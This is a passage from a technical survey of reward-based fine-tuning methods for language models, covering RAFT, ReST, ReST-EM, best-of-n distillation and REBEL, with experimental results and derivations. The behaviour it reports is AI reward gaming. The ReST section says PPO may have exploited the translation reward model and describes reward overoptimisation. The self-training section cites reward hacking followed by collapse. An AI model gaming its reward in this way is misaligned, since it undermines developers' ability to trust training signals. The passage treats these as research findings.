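Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on LLaMA-7B with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of dialogues in which people chose the more helpful or harmless of two responses. They fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model that picked the preferred response about 75% of the time. RAFT and PPO started from the fine-tuned model and used this reward model. The table gives results on 4,608 held-out prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts held-out chosen responses, so lower is better.

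| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Mean response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.772 | 3.781 | 145 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 | 128 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 | 125 |
| RAFT, n = 8 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 146 |
| RAFT, n = 32 | 2.294 | 4.031 | 156 |

In the main comparison, RAFT at $n = 32$ achieved higher reward and lower perplexity than PPO with a coefficient of 0.1, and it used a more varied vocabulary. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.85 brought RAFT's reward to 2.329.

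The reward model that guided the training also produced these scores, so Dong and colleagues had GPT-4 and seven people compare responses to 100 prompts. Against PPO with a coefficient of 0.1, GPT-4 preferred RAFT 65 to 32 with 3 ties, and people preferred it 66 to 14 with 20 ties. Against PPO with a coefficient of 0.05, GPT-4 preferred RAFT 69 to 28, but people preferred it only 44 to 32, with 24 ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 44 to 32 about one time in five. RAFT's responses were also around a quarter longer than PPO's, and judges often favour longer responses.

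RAFT took 5 hours to train at $n = 8$, about 6 at $n = 16$ and 7 at $n = 32$, while the fastest PPO run took 8.7. Runs with larger $n$ needed only 10 to 12 rounds, which offset some of the extra sampling. At 2,048 prompts per round, $n = 32$ still required at least 650,000 generated responses, more than twice as many as $n = 8$.

The comparison between RAFT and PPO was uneven. PPO with full fine-tuning ran out of memory, so Dong and colleagues trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and learns small added matrices, whereas they updated all the weights for RAFT. LoRA may have lowered PPO's reward, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the algorithm. For PPO, they searched over three KL coefficients and two learning rates and left most other settings at the software's defaults.

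The margin also depends on the runs compared. PPO with the weaker KL penalty reached a reward of 2.16, slightly above RAFT at $n = 8$. RAFT's clearer advantage is that it reached a similar reward with much less damage to perplexity (3.921 against 4.469). Dong and colleagues found that RAFT balanced reward and perplexity better only once the reward passed 1.85, and that it may not outperform PPO when a developer wants only a slight modification to the model.

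The experiment is good evidence that RAFT can compete with a PPO setup that fits on modest hardware. It is weaker evidence about policy gradients in general, because Ahmadian and colleagues later beat PPO with a simpler policy-gradient method, and the comparison predates the use of RLOO and GRPO on language models.

### Noisy rewards

Dong and colleagues expected RAFT to tolerate errors in the reward better than PPO because it uses only the ranking. To test this, they corrupted the reward in three ways. The first run added random noise with standard deviation 1 to every score. The second changed scores for only 20% of prompts, giving all responses to the same prompt a shared offset between −0.75 and 1, plus noise. The third applied offsets and noise to 20% of individual responses. RAFT at $n = 32$ stayed close to its noise-free training curve, while PPO converged much more slowly and lost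 true reward.

A rough calculation shows why random noise harms RAFT so little. If scores for a single prompt were roughly normal, the starting model's best-of-8 and best-of-32 rewards imply a standard deviation of about 1.25. Selecting on scores with added noise of 1 would then keep 1.25/√(1.25² + 1), or about 78%, of the gain in true reward. RAFT would sometimes train on the second- or third-best response, which is still far better than average.

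The shared offset is a less informative test because it cancels whenever an algorithm compares responses to the same prompt, as RLOO and GRPO also do. The PPO runs sampled one response per prompt, so the offset could not cancel. They also omitted the usual centring of rewards near zero, which Dong and colleagues say makes PPO more stable. The results therefore support comparing several responses to each prompt more than they support discarding the lower-scored ones. Dong and colleagues present them as initial evidence.

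### RRHF and rejection-sampling fine-tuning

RRHF (Rank Responses to align language models with Human Feedback) appeared at about the same time as RAFT and also trains on high-scored responses. Dong and colleagues note that RRHF collects responses from a range of sources, while RAFT mainly samples from the model being trained, so its data improve as the model does. Unlike RAFT, RRHF also has a ranking loss, which penalises the model for giving a worse response a higher probability per token than a better one, so lower-scored responses affect training too.

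Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) keeps every response that passes a filter, usually a verifier's check of the final answer, and often stops after one round. Some papers, including *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025), use the names RAFT and RFT interchangeably, but the two methods have different targets. If B and C pass the filter in the example and A fails, RFT's target is 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C at any $n$. More samples give more training data but don't shift the target, and a second exact round with the same filter changes nothing. In best-of-n, a larger $n$ or another round moves the target further towards C.

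Keeping every correct response also weights prompts unequally. At $n = 8$, a problem the model solves 90% of the time supplies about seven training examples on average, and one it solves 10% of the time supplies fewer than one. Yao and colleagues correct for this by drawing more samples for the prompts where they most reduce gradient noise, which they judge from each prompt's acceptance rate and gradient size. On mathematics problems, their version of RAFT converged two to four times as fast as plain RAFT. The same allocation improved GRPO, so the benefit is not specific to RAFT.

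### Matching the best-of-n distribution more closely

Fine-tuning on the highest-scored responses minimises the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)} \| \pi_\theta)$. This loss penalises the model heavily for rarely giving responses that best-of-n often returns, and much less for giving responses that best-of-n would reject. This imbalance would not matter if the model fit $\pi^{(n)}$ perfectly, but real models fit imperfectly, and several methods published in 2024 use other losses to bring the model closer to $\pi^{(n)}$.

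One option is to minimise the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^{(n)})$, which penalises the model for producing samples that best-of-n would seldom return. When scores are continuous, best-of-n is the RLHF optimum for the reward $\log F(r)$, so minimising this divergence is an RLHF problem with $\log F(r)$ in place of $r$, and its gradient is a policy gradient. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) solves it with PPO.

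The new reward depends on $F$, which Amini and colleagues estimate by scoring a set of reference samples for each prompt before training starts. After that, $n$ is only a number in the loss, so $n = 100$ takes no more samples than $n = 4$. Estimates from 250 samples were statistically indistinguishable from those from 600, and training with only 32 samples remained competitive.

Converting rewards to ranks also changes which improvements count most. The original scores in the example are equally spaced, but at $n = 4$ the reward that makes best-of-n optimal is 0.82 higher for B than for A and only 0.28 higher for C than for B. Training a model to match best-of-n therefore mostly teaches it to avoid bad responses.

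| Method | Responses it trains on | What the loss matches |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT | Winners from the current model | Best-of-n, by forward KL |
| Variational best-of-n | The policy's own samples, ranked against reference samples | Best-of-n, by reverse KL |
| BOND | Winners and the policy's own samples | Best-of-n, by a weighted sum of both divergences |
| BoNBoN | The best and worst of n reference samples | The best-worst gap in log-ratio, plus forward KL |

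BoNBoN, the training method that Gui and colleagues derived from their analysis of best-of-n, avoids policy gradients by using the worst sample as well as the best. Under $\pi^{(n)}$ with continuous scores, the log-ratio to the reference model is $\log n + (n-1)\log u$, where $u$ is the response's quantile. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$ for the best of $n$ samples and $-(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n)$ for the worst, so the expected gap between their log-ratios is

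$$(n-1)\Big(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\Big),$$

or 5.5 for $n = 4$. BoNBoN fits the model's gap to this value by squared error and adds the usual fine-tuning loss on the winner. In dialogue tests at $n = 8$, Gui and colleagues found that it won more comparisons than other training methods for a given change in response length.

Plain fine-tuning on winners did worse than these losses in two experiments. Sessa and colleagues trained a summarisation model towards best-of-8 with the forward divergence (plain fine-tuning on winners), the reverse divergence and an equal mix. The mix came close to best-of-8 on both divergences and raised the reward about as much as the reverse divergence did, while the forward divergence alone raised it less. Amini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, and found that fine-tuning on winners moved the model too far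 from the reference for the reward it gained. Both experiments used winners from a fixed reference model, so neither directly tests RAFT, which draws fresh samples.

The ranking among the newer methods is less clear, since each paper's own method did best in its own tests. In the film-review experiment, Amini and colleagues pooled the runs of every training method and kept those that no other run beat on both KL and win rate. Half of these used variational best-of-n, 42% DPO, 4% PPO and 4% BoNBoN. When they used mean reward instead of win rate, PPO's share rose to 33% and DPO's fell to 10%. On Reddit summaries, scored by a separate, larger reward model, variational best-of-n beat PPO at low sampling temperatures and roughly equalled it at high ones.

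BOND also uses the $n^t$ result by repeating its training at $n = 2$ or 4 with a target that moves with the policy. In the summarisation tests, these runs kept improving after single-target runs at $n$ = 4, 8 and 16 had levelled off. Sessa and colleagues simplified this into J-BOND, which needs only three samples per prompt: one from the policy and two from an anchor, a slowly updated average of the policy's past weights. J-BOND fine-tunes on the better of the two anchor samples. It also gives the policy's sample a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both anchor samples and 0 otherwise. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is $-\tfrac14 \log 16 = \log 0.5$, the value $\log F$ would give. On a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters, J-BOND had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline at any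 of four penalty strengths.

The gain over plain fine-tuning thus comes largely from bringing back a policy gradient, which J-BOND does without a value network. Repeated distillation also takes a lot of compute. Yang, Mei and colleagues call iterative BOND "prohibitively expensive in practice" and propose a squared-error method that approximates its end point. Their results are competitive with or better than J-BOND's.

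More recent work questions whether a model should imitate best-of-n if its users will still sample several responses. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) trains a model to raise the expected maximum reward of $k$ samples. For each prompt, the method forms every possible group of $k$ from the sampled responses and credits each member with the group's highest reward. With four responses scored 0, 0, 1 and 2 and $k = 2$, their total credits, divided by the number of groups, are 0.5, 0.5, 0.67 and 1. Raising a response's score from 1 to 2 therefore adds twice as much credit as raising it from 0 to 1, whereas best-of-n distillation favours avoiding the worst responses. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes how a model trained this way learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, and explores more as the number of samples grows.

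## ReST and ReST-EM: repeated self-training on filtered samples

RAFT samples a new batch of responses for every round of fine-tuning. Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) samples much less often. It generates one large dataset, fine-tunes on it several times with an increasingly strict filter, and only then samples again. Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on machine translation. A later variant, ReST-EM, does not tighten the filter and uses a verifier on mathematics and code.

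### Grow and Improve

ReST has an outer loop, Grow, and an inner loop, Improve.

1. **Grow.** Sample many responses to each prompt from the current policy, score them with the reward model, and add them to the original training data (for translation, sentences that people translated).
2. **Improve.** Keep the examples that score above a threshold $\tau_1$ and fine-tune on them. Then raise the threshold to $\tau_2$, filter the same dataset again and fine-tune further, and so on.

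The next Grow step samples from the policy that the last Improve step produced. The first threshold must exceed the dataset's mean reward, so that a model imitating the remaining examples would score above that mean. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, Gulcehre and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.7 to as high as 0.99.

In the running example, a threshold of 0.5 removes A and gives the same target as RFT, with probability 0.8 on B and 0.2 on C. Raising the threshold to 1.5 leaves only C and increases the target's KL divergence from the sampling policy from 0.69 to 2.30.

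Training at lower thresholds first helps because a strict filter leaves little data, and language models quickly overfit small datasets. In the example, about 50 of 100 samples pass the threshold of 0.5 but only 10 pass 1.5. ReST therefore starts with the larger set, and each Improve step continues from the previous policy at a lower learning rate. A model that fitted each filtered set exactly would gain nothing from training at 0.5 first, because filtering at 1.5 would give the same target either way.

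Gulcehre and colleagues mix in the original data to stop the policy from drifting too far. This only partly works, because the threshold also filters the original data. Suppose the human answer in the example is B, and human data make up half the mix. Before filtering, the proportions are 0.25 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.05 for C. A threshold of 0.5 removes A and leaves B at 0.93 and C at 0.07, so the human data keep the policy from shifting toward C. A threshold of 1.5 removes B as well, and the target is again C alone.

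A single threshold also applies the same cutoff to every prompt, so a difficult sentence with no translation above 0.9 contributes nothing. Gulcehre and colleagues tried a separate threshold for each sentence that kept a fixed top share of its translations. The results were similar, and the gains flattened once the filter kept less than the top 10%. They describe RAFT as a special case of ReST, with one Improve step per Grow step and a fixed quantile as the threshold.

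### Translation results and human ratings

The comparison with PPO used a German-to-English dataset, with 100 sampled translations per sentence, or about 16 million per Grow step. The reward came from Metric X, a learned model that scores a translation without comparing it to a human translation.

| Training | Mean reward (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.9 |
| PPO | 71.6 |
| ReST, one Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
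| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |

Filtering accounts for most of the gain from the first Grow step. Training on the model's own unfiltered samples added 1.0 point, and the four Improve steps added another 5.9. PPO used 24 million samples and ReST with one Grow step used 16 million, so extra samples do not explain ReST's advantage over PPO.

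PPO's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues take this as a sign that PPO may have been exploiting the reward model. But PPO's reward rose by only 0.7, so it changed the translations a good deal for little gain in reward. That looks more like a problem with this PPO run than a limit of policy gradients.

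Human raters then scored translations from 0 to 6. Every ReST variant beat the supervised model, but the raters ranked the variants differently from the reward model. The reward kept rising with a second Grow step, whereas raters gave higher scores after only one, so the 83.1 in the table is not evidence of better translations.

Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the original data, a case of reward overoptimisation. The reward model was erratic on poor translations and sometimes gave a higher score when a translation repeated a sentence. Plain fine-tuning earned more reward than the other training losses they tried in the Improve step, though raters scored a variant with a learned value function and a KL penalty well.

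### ReST-EM as expectation-maximisation

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) adapted ReST to problems with a verifier. Each round of ReST-EM samples many solutions per problem from the current model, discards the wrong ones and fine-tunes on the rest, without adding human solutions. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a method for fitting models with unobserved variables by alternating between estimating those variables and refitting the model.

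Each response has a weight $f(r(y)) \ge 0$ that never decreases as the reward rises. The aim is to maximise the logarithm of the policy's average weight, $\log \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) f(r(y))$. With a verifier, $f$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, so the average weight is the probability of a correct response.

Take any distribution $q$ that avoids zero-weight responses. Then

$$\log \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) f(r(y)) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log f(r(y))] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)}_{\text{lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*), \qquad q^*(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y) f(r(y))}{\sum_{y'} \pi_\theta(y') f(r(y'))}.$$

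The last term is never negative, which is why the rest is a lower bound. Each round of EM has two steps.

- **E-step:** set $q$ to $q^*$ for the current policy. The last term becomes zero, so the bound equals the objective.
- **M-step:** hold $q$ fixed and change $\theta$ to raise the bound. Only $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ depends on $\theta$, and minimising it means fine-tuning on samples from $q$.

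The objective cannot fall during the M-step, because it starts equal to the bound and cannot drop below it. This guarantee covers only the training prompts and assumes exact calculation, so performance on new problems could still decline.

With a verifier, we can draw exact samples from $q^*$ by sampling from the current policy and discarding wrong answers. Yao and colleagues reach the same algorithm by treating the chain of reasoning as the unobserved variable. In their version, $q^*$ is the distribution of the model's reasoning given that the final answer is correct.

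As with ReST's filter, the first gradient step of the M-step is a policy gradient with $f(r)$ as the reward if fine-tuning starts from the current policy. Later steps differ because a policy-gradient method soon samples again, while EM keeps training on the old samples until the next round.

Training on every correct sample with equal weight targets the average success rate across problems. Giving each problem the same total weight targets the average logarithm of the success rate, which puts more emphasis on hard problems. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, which falls between these two weightings.

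### Other methods as choices of weight and sampling

Several older methods fit the same scheme with a different weight or a different way of finding good responses. The table gives the probabilities of A, B and C in the running example after one and two exact rounds.

| Weight | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, threshold 0.5 | 0, 0.80, 0.20 | 0, 0.80, 0.20 |
| Pass or fail, threshold 1.5 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
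| The reward itself | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Exponential of the reward | 0.22, 0.47, 0.32 | 0.06, 0.33, 0.61 |
| RAFT, n = 4 | 0.06, 0.59, 0.34 | 0.00, 0.19, 0.81 |

Reward-weighted regression, a 2007 method used in robotics, sets the weight to $e^{r}$. One exact round from the reference model gives the RLHF optimum at $\beta = 1$. The weights multiply, so a second round gives $e^{2r}$, the optimum at $\beta = 0.5$. Each further round allows the model to move further from the original reference model.

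RAFT fits less well because the weight it gives a response depends on the response's rank among the current policy's samples. That weight therefore changes from round to round instead of being a fixed function of the reward.

Expert iteration (2017) improves the E-step with a tree search, guided by the policy, that finds better answers than the policy would alone. The policy then learns to imitate those answers. ReST-EM replaces the search with plain sampling.

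STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) generates one answer per problem by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and keeps the answer if it is correct. This departs from the E-step, because a greedy answer isn't a random draw from $q^*$. A model might solve a problem in 40% of its samples but still get it wrong with greedy decoding, so this step would yield no data for that problem. STaR then shows the model the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. Singh et al. and Yao et al. both tried this and found that the model often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

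Another difference is that ReST fine-tunes the latest model in each round, while ReST-EM, like STaR, fine-tunes the base pretrained model on the newest data. Progress still carries over between rounds because a better model generated that data. Each new model is only one fine-tuning run away from the base model, which limits overfitting to the task. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on code. Both scored about the same on APPS, the benchmark used for training, but restarting from the base model did substantially better on HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside the training data.

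### What later rounds can add when answers are right or wrong

With a verifier, any threshold between 0 and 1 keeps the same responses, so ReST's rising filter has no purpose. As with RFT, repeating the whole round has no effect either if the model fits its target exactly. The E-step gives

$$q^*(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}]}{p}, \qquad p = \text{the current probability of success}.$$

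A model that matched $q^*$ would answer every solvable training problem correctly every time, so the next filter would reject nothing.

In practice, later rounds can help for two reasons. First, fine-tuning only approximates the target, and what the model learns from one problem can transfer to others, including test problems. Second, the model may solve training problems that it failed before. If its chance of solving a problem with one sample is 1%, the chance that 32 samples include a correct solution is only 28%. If training on other problems raises the single-sample chance to 5%, the chance for 32 samples rises to 81%, and the problem will probably enter the next dataset.

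*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) derives this feedback loop mathematically. As a model improves, more of its samples are accepted, which gives it more data to learn from, until the improvement saturates. The paper also derives conditions under which moving from easy to hard problems gives better guarantees than training on a fixed mixture.

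### ReST-EM on PaLM 2

Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models on two benchmarks. MATH has 7,500 training problems from mathematics competitions, and the introductory part of APPS has 2,342 programming problems. In each round, they sampled 32 solutions per MATH problem and 64 per APPS problem. On MATH, test accuracy rose by 5.9 points for a smaller model and 6.3 for the largest. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4.

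Most of the gain on MATH came from the first round. On APPS, the second round lowered test accuracy, and HumanEval scores fell too. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily for both MATH and APPS, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would affect APPS more because it has about a third as many problems.

To test whether repeated rounds helped, they also ran a single round on MATH with three times as many samples. It reached 40.3%, compared with 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. These differences are small, given that each result comes from a single training run. Training on 4,000 problems also gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, which they said might be due to variation between runs.

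The model's own solutions were better training data than human ones, even when both datasets had one solution for each of the same roughly 5,000 problems. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because the model's solutions are closer to what it would already write. The largest gains came on problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. These problems had enough correct samples to learn from but still left room for improvement.

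### Pass@k: better answers or only more reliable ones

A higher score on one attempt can mean that the model solves new problems, or that it more reliably solves those it could already solve sometimes. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a problem with success probability $p$ per sample,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k,$$

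and the benchmark score is the average over problems.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time before training. After training, it solves the first 50% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 25% because the model is more reliable on the first problem, but pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50% because it can no longer solve the second.

Singh and colleagues did not see such a loss. The largest PaLM 2 model did better after ReST-EM at every $k$ they tested on MATH and code, and the gap was usually widest at $k = 1$. When they took the most common of 64 answers to each MATH problem, the trained model got 48.8% correct, compared with 44.0% for the base model.

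Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, did find a crossover. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to write short programs that transform text, and an interpreter checked each program exactly. After two rounds of self-training, the model solved more tasks than the starting model within 8 samples but fewer within 64.

| Tasks | Model | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
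|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% |
| Easy | After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | Before self-training | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| Hard | After two rounds | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The starting model also outperformed the trained model at 64 samples in all four independent training runs. The experiment used one small model on one artificial task, so it shows that the narrowing can happen, but not how common it is. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting models and found no consistent loss of pass@$k$, but only for $k$ up to 10. In Strozzi's experiment the trained model was still ahead at 8 samples, so testing only up to that point would have missed the crossover.

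### When self-training stops improving

Later, larger comparisons showed the same diminishing returns as on MATH. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on medical exam questions (MedQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table gives accuracy averaged over the models and both tasks. All methods started from 62.45%.

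| Method | Samples per question | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1 per round | 64.31 | 65.06 | 64.82 |
| ReST-EM | 10 per round | 67.15 | 69.02 | 69.73 |
| RFT | 30 in one round | 67.42 | – | – |

ReST-EM gained 4.7 points in the first round, 1.9 in the second and 0.7 in the third. RFT drew the same total number of samples from the starting model and ended 2.3 points lower, even though it had more than twice as many correct solutions to train on. Like the smaller difference on PaLM 2, this indicates that extra samples from an unchanged model soon stop helping, while a new round with an improved model still helps. But repeated rounds don't necessarily match a policy gradient. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), three rounds of RFT on a counting task closed only 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap to GRPO.

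On MedQA, the harder task, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 65.3% in the second round and did not improve in the third, a plateau that the averages hide. It reached 74.0% when it trained on solutions to the same questions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, so it could have learned more from these questions than it did from its own filtered samples.

Part of the reason is that easy questions dominated the accepted data. With ten attempts per question, the 7-billion-parameter model found no correct solution to more than 500 of the roughly 8,300 MedQA training questions. Zhong and colleagues recover some of the failures by finding points where the reasoning had already reached the right answer before going wrong. They cut the reasoning there and prompt the model to answer. Together with a filter against repetitive reasoning, this raised the average after three rounds to 71.33%,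 though the gains still shrank from round to round.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, offer a mathematical account of the slowdown for models that judge their own answers. Let $U_s$ be the model's average uncertainty (negative log-likelihood) about a single sampled response, and $U_v$ its uncertainty about the best of several responses that it has scored itself. The gap $G = U_s - U_v$ measures how much selection improves on a single attempt. Sun and colleagues assume that this gap drives learning:

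$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta(kG - b), \qquad \alpha > \beta.$$

Subtracting the equations and solving for the gap gives

$$G(t) = \frac{b}{k} + \Big(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\Big)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}.$$

The gap therefore shrinks exponentially to $b/k$, where learning stops. The total fall in $U_s$ is $\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}(G_0 - b/k)$, so a model gains more if its judgement is much better than its first attempts.

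The curves fitted ten epochs of training on Phi-4-mini well, with $R^2$ above 0.9. But Sun and colleagues assume the equations instead of deriving them from how networks learn, and an exponential with adjustable constants will fit many curves that level off. And $U_s$ measures the language model's confidence, which can increase without its answers becoming more correct. In these runs accuracy also rose, from 30% to 45% on the MATH training problems. The equations are most useful for estimating from the first few epochs when further training will stop helping.

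Even with a perfect verifier, training can run out of useful problems while many remain unsolved. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, filtering improves on a single attempt by $1-p$, provided that at least one sample is correct. This gain disappears as $p$ approaches 1. When $p$ is close to 0, there is usually no correct sample to keep.

Accuracy can also decline after the plateau, particularly if the filter accepts bad reasoning. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) trained a model on GSM8K for five rounds and tested it on 500 MATH problems. When the filter checked only the final answer, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 47.2% in two rounds and then fell to 46.2%. Accuracy kept rising, to 51.2%, when the filter also checked the arithmetic and logic, which excluded about a third of the solutions with correct answers. The drop amounts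 to five test problems and could be noise, but the gap between the two filters after five rounds is 25 problems, which is less likely to be noise.

The risk is greater without any external check. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which a model treated its own most common answer as correct. Performance improved at first, but prolonged training led to reward hacking and a sudden collapse. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) found that models trained with the policy-gradient methods REINFORCE and GRPO also improved and then fell back.

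Later rounds can yield more if the model uses the filtered solutions as starting points for new attempts. *ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) does this with a method called ReST-GRPO. The method drops problems on which all of the model's solutions score about the same, since GRPO learns only from differences in score. For each remaining problem, it cuts off the highest-scored solution partway, usually early, and has the model write new endings, which GRPO then trains on.

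They compared this with ReST-DPO, which filters samples as ReST-EM does but trains with the DPO loss. Across four models in their main coding results, a second round of ReST-DPO changed the average score by at most 0.3 points, while a second round of ReST-GRPO added 1.8 to 5.1 points. Because ReST-DPO uses a different loss, the comparison doesn't test ReST-EM directly. All methods also used the same very low learning rate, which may not have suited them equally. ReST-GRPO needs at least one high-scoring solution to cut, so it can't start from a problem the model has never solved.

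## REBEL: fitting the policy to differences in reward

For each prompt, REBEL takes two responses and adjusts the policy until the change in their relative probability matches the difference between their rewards. It trains on both good and bad responses, whereas RAFT and ReST use the reward only to choose which responses the model should imitate.

### Deriving the loss

Each round starts from the current policy $\pi_t$ and aims for the best trade-off between reward and distance from that policy:

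$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

This is the RLHF objective with $\pi_t$ in place of the reference model and $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$, so the solution has the same form:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}.$$

Gao and colleagues remove the intractable $Z$ in the same way as DPO. They take logarithms and solve for the reward:

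$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} + \log Z\Big].$$

They then subtract the same equation for a second response $y'$ to the same prompt. Both equations contain the same $\log Z$, which cancels:

$$r(y) - r(y') = \frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\Big].$$

A real network can't satisfy this equation for every pair at once, so REBEL fits it by least squares. Write $d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_t(y)$ for the log-ratio of the policy in training to the policy at the start of the round. The loss on one pair is

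$$\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}\big[d(y) - d(y')\big] - \big[r(y) - r(y')\big]\Big)^2.$$

Usually both responses come from $\pi_t$, but one may come from another source, such as a fixed dataset. After a few passes over the pairs, the trained model becomes $\pi_{t+1}$ and generates the next batch.

### One pair, then several rounds

In the running example, C's reward is 1 higher than B's. Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so the loss on this pair is 1. With $\eta = 1$, the loss reaches zero when C's log-ratio exceeds B's by 1, which raises the ratio of C's probability to B's from 0.25 to 0.25 × 2.718 = 0.68. The KL-regularised optimum at $\beta = 1$ has the same ratio, 0.318/0.467.

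This pair alone doesn't determine the policy. If the model has one logit per response, gradient descent on the pair raises C's logit by 0.5, lowers B's by 0.5 and leaves A's unchanged. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, so A, the worst response, is now more likely than before. Fitting the pair A and B as well corrects this, because only the optimum, with probabilities 0.215, 0.467 and 0.318, satisfies both equations.

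The next round measures its log-ratios from this new policy, so exact rounds compound as they do in reward-weighted regression. A second round moves the probabilities to about 0.06, 0.33 and 0.61, and a third to 0.01, 0.16 and 0.83, the RLHF optimum at $\beta = 1/3$. So $1/\eta$ limits the drift in each round but not the total drift. To limit the total, Gao and colleagues subtract a penalty $\gamma \log(\pi_t(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ from the reward. Exact rounds then converge to the RLHF optimum with $\beta = \gamma$, as long as $\eta\gamma$ is below 2. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\eta = 1$, the example reaches that optimum in one round and stays there. Their summarisation runs used $\gamma = 0.05, for which each exact round would close only 5% of the remaining distance in log-ratio.

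When a verifier supplies the reward, an exact round of REBEL multiplies the odds of success on a problem by $e^\eta$. With $\eta = 1$, a success rate of 50% rises to 73% after one round and 88% after two, whereas an exact round of filtering takes the success rate on any solvable training problem straight to 100%.

### Mirror descent, natural policy gradient and RLOO

If every fit were exact, REBEL would be mirror descent, a classical optimisation method. The KL form of mirror descent multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its scaled reward, then renormalises. The mean reward would then never fall between rounds, and the shortfall from the best policy would shrink in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds.

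Natural policy gradient approximates this update for a network. It limits how much each step changes the policy's distribution, whereas an ordinary gradient step limits the change in the weights. The method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly small changes in the weights alter the distribution. Gao and colleagues show that REBEL's loss gives the natural gradient update if one replaces the log-ratios with a linear approximation around the current weights and solves the least-squares problem exactly.

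In the example, the ordinary policy gradient moves the three logits in proportion to −0.30, +0.16 and +0.14. The natural gradient with $\eta = 1$ moves them by the advantages, −0.6, +0.4 and +1.4, so C's low probability no longer shrinks its update. The differences between these moves equal the differences between the rewards, so with three free logits the step lands on the $\beta = 1$ optimum. The matrix has a row and a column for each weight, so it is impractical to invert for a language model with billions of weights. REBEL instead runs ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss.

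The first of those gradient steps is nothing new. The gradient of the loss on a pair is $-2/\eta$ times

$$\Big(\big[r(y) - r(y')\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\big[d(y) - d(y')\big]\Big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y')\big).$$

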